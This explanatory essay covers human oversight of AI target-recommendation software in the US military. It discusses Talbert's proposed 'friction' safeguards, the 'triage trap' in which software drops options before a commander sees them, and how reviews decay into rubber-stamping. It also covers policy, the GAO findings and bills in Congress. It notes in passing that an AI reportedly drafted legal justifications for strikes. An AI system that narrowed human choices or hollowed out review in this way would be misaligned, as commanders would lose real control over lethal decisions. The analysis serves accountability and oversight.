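Better displays, shorter lists and proofs that no plan exists all change what software shows a commander. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, thinks such changes will fail in a force that rewards only speed. In January 2026 he proposed adding "friction", his term for deliberately slowing the targeting process at a few points. Legal scholars and members of Congress have made overlapping proposals, but hardly any address how long a review should take.

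### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert describes a "triage trap" in which software searches the images, ranks what it finds and passes on only the top result. The other results are dropped before the commander knows there was a choice. Military rules on command do not address this, because they specify who may decide but were written on the assumption that this person can see the options.

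Talbert distinguishes the triage trap, in which a commander sees one target and can only approve or refuse it, from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and picks the one the software recommends despite evidence for another. Training people to be more sceptical helps with automation bias but does little about the triage trap, because even a sceptic can't weigh targets they haven't been shown. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to state when software must show alternatives.

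The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, but it is less sharp than he suggests. Automation bias, as usually defined, includes failing to notice what the machine does not flag. A commander who receives one target could ask what else the software found, and not asking may be a sign of too much trust in the software.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team was using software to search a hotel's camera footage for a man from the other side. The man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit, and the software ranked that camera's footage below better matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the software's error because the low-ranked footage was still available and a separate source gave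 a reason to look at it.

### Five safeguards and the evidence for them

Talbert accepts that his safeguards require time and staff, and that people under pressure will work around them or comply without thinking. The table lists some ways this could happen.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How it can become a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person finds the target and another authorises the strike | Nobody takes a fresh look | A second person, and time to brief them | The second person reads the same file and agrees |
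| The software hides its confidence score until the analyst records a first judgement | A high score pulls the analyst towards approval | Some seconds per case | Analysts enter "yes" to make the score appear |
| The decision-maker gives a one-sentence reason | Approval without thought | Perhaps 20 seconds per case | People paste the same sentence every time |
| Challenging a target is as easy as approving it | Approval wins because it is less work | Staff time to investigate each challenge | The button exists, but superiors punish anyone who uses it |
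| The software shows rival explanations, other targets or its uncertainty | The triage trap | Reading time | The software adds a rival that nobody would believe |

Talbert reports no experiments on these safeguards, so the evidence has to come from studies of other tasks.

**Separating finding targets from authorising strikes** is already the practice in most US dynamic targeting, as Talbert points out. For small units, he suggests a short mental break or a second check instead. None of the experiments described earlier measured how many errors a second person catches. The second person also needs different evidence, since two checks can share the same error, as when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile in 2003. At five minutes each, a second review of 1,000 nominations would add about 83 hours of work.

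**Hiding the confidence score** has the best experimental support, although the experiment tested a stronger measure, withholding the AI's advice itself. In the timed puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, people followed less of the AI's poor advice when they had to answer before seeing it. Talbert would hide only the score and show the recommendation from the start. That is closer to the condition in which people followed more of the poor advice, so his version may leave much of the anchoring in place.

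A force could also hide the recommendation, but this is difficult in targeting because a case's arrival in the queue already suggests that the software classified it as a target. The force could mix in sites that the software did not nominate, so that reviewers could no longer assume that every case was a recommendation, though the extra cases would take up some of their time.

The decision-maker must give **a one-sentence reason** why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and the authorisation pauses if they cannot put it plainly. None of the experiments covered here tested such a rule. It would probably expose a reviewer who had not opened the file, but a reviewer who had confirmed only that Lavender's target was a man could still write a fluent sentence. The rule would be stricter if the sentence had to include one fact from outside the nominating software, such as the date of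 the latest image. Software that drafts legal justifications, as Claude reportedly did in Maven, should not write the sentence.

**Making challenges easy** is partly a matter of design. Talbert argues that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, approval becomes the default. He also wants quick access to the source data. No study described earlier varied the number of clicks, and equal clicks would not make the two choices equally easy for an officer whose superiors count approvals. Resolving a challenge also takes much longer than making one. If reviewers challenge 5% of 1,000 nominations and each challenge takes half an hour to resolve, that takes 25 hours. The strike must also wait until someone has answered the challenge. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated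 intelligence before the Minab strike. If that is correct, commanders knew of at least some doubts and the attack still went ahead.

**Showing rival explanations** is the only one of the five proposals that directly addresses the triage trap, and the evidence on it is mixed. The Navy's TADMUS display did something similar but was tested only on a small scale. In the delivery-drone experiment, a single option worked best, but that option was always right. Rival explanations are worth the extra reading when the software's first choice is likely to be wrong. They also have to draw on data that the first choice left out. A program that had only the old database entry for Minab could have offered "barracks" or "naval store" as rivals, but not "school".

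### What 20 seconds costs

Suppose each written reason takes 20 seconds. For 1,000 approvals, the total is

1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours of reviewer time

Four reviewers would each spend about 83 minutes on the review. The time needed is also small over a whole campaign. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets that US and Israeli forces struck in Iran over 40 days. Reviewing each target for 20 seconds would have taken about 94 hours in total, or less than two and a half hours a day across both forces.

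The extra time is harder to absorb in a unit that is already overloaded. The four reviewers in the earlier example were falling behind by 12 nominations an hour. With another 20 seconds on each nomination, they would fall behind by 15 an hour and be tempted to catch up by shortening the review itself. A commander who adds the safeguard therefore also needs to add staff or cut the number of nominations.

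### Extending meaningful human control to decision support

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners used it to rule out arrangements where a person is present but has no real influence. Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-support systems need the same standard, because a person with too little time may have no more influence over a recommendation than over an autonomous weapon.

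Their model is a position that the ICRC took on autonomous weapons in 2021. As they restate it, people must be able to judge whether a weapon's design or use restricts it to lawful targets, and to intervene if it does not. This presupposes limits on how long, how widely and on what scale a force uses the weapon. For decision support, the person must be in a position to

- assess whether what the software claims to have detected is really there,
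- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation,
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and
- filter the software's information and advice.

Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons for human control over weapons: a person can catch the machine's failures, answer for the result and act as a moral agent. They consider catching failures especially important for decision support. They argue that even if a person always makes the final decision, that person cannot catch a failure without the time and information to look for one.

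To put the standard into practice, they propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in "reflective skepticism". The training should also address selective adherence, in which people accept advice only when it fits what they already believe. A reviewer may reject many recommendations but approve every one that matches a stereotype, so a high rejection rate does not prove sound checking.

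The ICRC's version of the standard presupposes limits on scale, but the version for decision support leaves them out, and none of the three measures restricts the number of nominations. This gap is important because a commander could train reviewers well, give them an excellent interface and still send each of them 180 cases an hour. The phrase "in a position to" also needs a test. A force could define it as catching, say, nine in ten planted errors at the working pace, and slow the pace until reviewers reach that rate.

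Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, but they recognise that relations between the major powers make one unlikely soon. They suggest putting the standard into national doctrine and military manuals, which might eventually lead to customary law.

### Fitting the amount of review to the risk

Not every nomination needs the same review. In 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff proposed a controller that adjusts review to the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance of risk. Others have since adopted the idea of adjusting oversight, but based the adjustment on different factors.

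Conklin and colleagues' 2026 design for submarines also takes the crew's condition into account, so that a busy sailor sees fewer low-value alerts. Two proposals in Congress address the risk posed by the AI system itself. According to Just Security, Section 1647 of the Senate's annual defence bill would have officials sort military AI into two tiers by how much human judgement is needed to limit the risk to troops and civilians. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or unusual outputs for additional human review.

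The tiers avoid a weakness of the 2022 design, in which a wrong classification could escape inspection if its confidence score was high. Officials would set the level of judgement beforehand, without relying on the score for a particular image. But a tier covers a whole system, and Maven handles both empty airfields and apartment blocks. Gillibrand's rule responds to individual cases, but it would miss mistakes that the software makes with high confidence. A force could combine the two by setting a minimum level of review for the system and adding more when the software is uncertain.

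### What US policy requires in 2026

The Pentagon's main rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. That version still appeared to be in effect in September 2026.

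The directive covers weapons, and a platform that only recommends targets may not count as one. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. This suggests its sponsors do not think the current text clearly covers such systems.

Decision support is therefore left to the law of war, ordinary targeting doctrine and general guidance on AI. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in the process. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". That is consistent with the policy, but an approval made in 20 seconds would be too.

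The Pentagon's general guidance is a set of six tenets for responsible AI, which it sent out in a 2021 memo. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the tenets, published on 14 October 2026. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she says the department has signalled that its staff should implement the tenets, but that they are "not a department instruction".

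The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Firmer figures come from Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reports that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan were incomplete in April.

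The main change of 2026 favours speed. In a January memo, the Pentagon announced an "AI-first" force, and its new AI strategy calls for redesigning military work around what AI software can do.

### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wanted the military to test systems under realistic time pressure and find out whether operators can interrupt them.

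Others focused on evidence after a strike. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not currently require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Nobody in Military Times' account proposed a minimum review time.

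The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he learned something from the man's face that a reviewer with a phone number and a score would not learn in ten minutes. The story therefore also shows why a review should not be judged by its length alone.

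Several bills would strengthen the human part of targeting. Just Security compares them, and these provisions come closest to a rule about the quality of review:

| Proposal | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|
| Senator Schiff's HALO Act | A commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements, and operators assess whether the software's outputs comply with the law |
| Senator Kelly's bill on human responsibility | Training in working with machines, and records of targeting decisions |
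| Senators Kelly and Cotton's WARP Act | The Pentagon studies when AI improves or weakens people's performance |
| Senate defence bill, Section 1647 | People can supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, and learn to question and override outputs |
| House defence bill, Section 1524 | The updated directive covers decision support, with rules on human intervention, testing and traceability |

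According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, the design and testing standards in Schiff's bill would apply to decision-support systems that identify, recommend or prioritise targets, as well as to systems that attack them. But the bill's requirement for an accountable commander concerns engagements with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would set rules on autonomous weapons, domestic spying and nuclear launch, according to her office. Those rules would leave a platform like Maven largely unaffected. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft calls the Act's undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement" a loophole. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bipartisan bill that would also write such oversight into federal law.

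Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills settles how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and that the legislation does not address the pace of operations. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the House and Senate are still negotiating the defence bill, so the final text could change.

No treaty sets a minimum review for a target nomination, though the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and Human Rights Watch prepared its briefing for informal UN talks in June 2026.

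A minimum review time would be easy to write into law and audit, but a reviewer could let the clock run while reading something else. A list of required checks, such as looking at a recent image and a count of residents, would be harder to fake. Lawmakers could require the checks and also have the force record the time, since a reviewer who marks five checks complete in 20 seconds has probably not done them.

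### When delay costs lives

The strongest objection to these proposals is the military one that, in Talbert's words, "slow can be dead". An enemy launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a town or kill the troops who were waiting for permission to strike. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and Lyngaas notes that the side that gets through it faster has an advantage. An enemy who learns that a review takes ten minutes can move every eight minutes. A force that holds back may also have to fight for longer, with more deaths on both sides.

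How much a delay matters depends on its length and on the target. Suppose launchers stay in place for 20 minutes on average after a drone finds them, and are equally likely to leave at any moment. A 20-second delay would let about 1.7% of them escape, and a five-minute delay would let about 22% escape. Either delay would make almost no difference for a building that has stood for 30 years, because the force can do the checking before it sets the time of the attack.

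Talbert's reply is to protect judgement where consequences are irreversible and let other parts of the process run at machine speed. He accepts that some safeguards must give way in missile defence, and would keep them for deliberate and strategic strikes. Irreversibility alone does not narrow the field much, because every lethal strike is irreversible, and so is the loss of a town that a launcher destroys. The time available does most of the sorting:

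- For an incoming missile, commanders set the limits beforehand.
- For a launcher that may fire soon, reviewers check its identity and who is nearby, and skip anything that would not change the decision.
- For a fixed site, or a man who sleeps at the same address every night, they do the full review, and the strike waits until they finish.

Striking quickly can also lose battles. Talbert cites open-source accounts of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes away from the real weapons. According to these accounts, which give little detail, the deceived side lost about half its forces. Software that ranks the most visible gun first will rank a good decoy first, and approving strikes faster then wastes missiles sooner. An analyst who asks why the gun has left no tracks in the sand might save the missile and the time needed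 to reload.

Confining the friction to non-urgent targets works only if commanders do not call everything urgent. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate the software, on which judgements should stay human. At the same time, they could define an urgent target, for instance as one likely to attack or disappear within the hour, and have each headquarters record how often it uses the label. If a headquarters marks 900 of its 1,000 targets as urgent and 600 of those are buildings, someone outside it should ask why.
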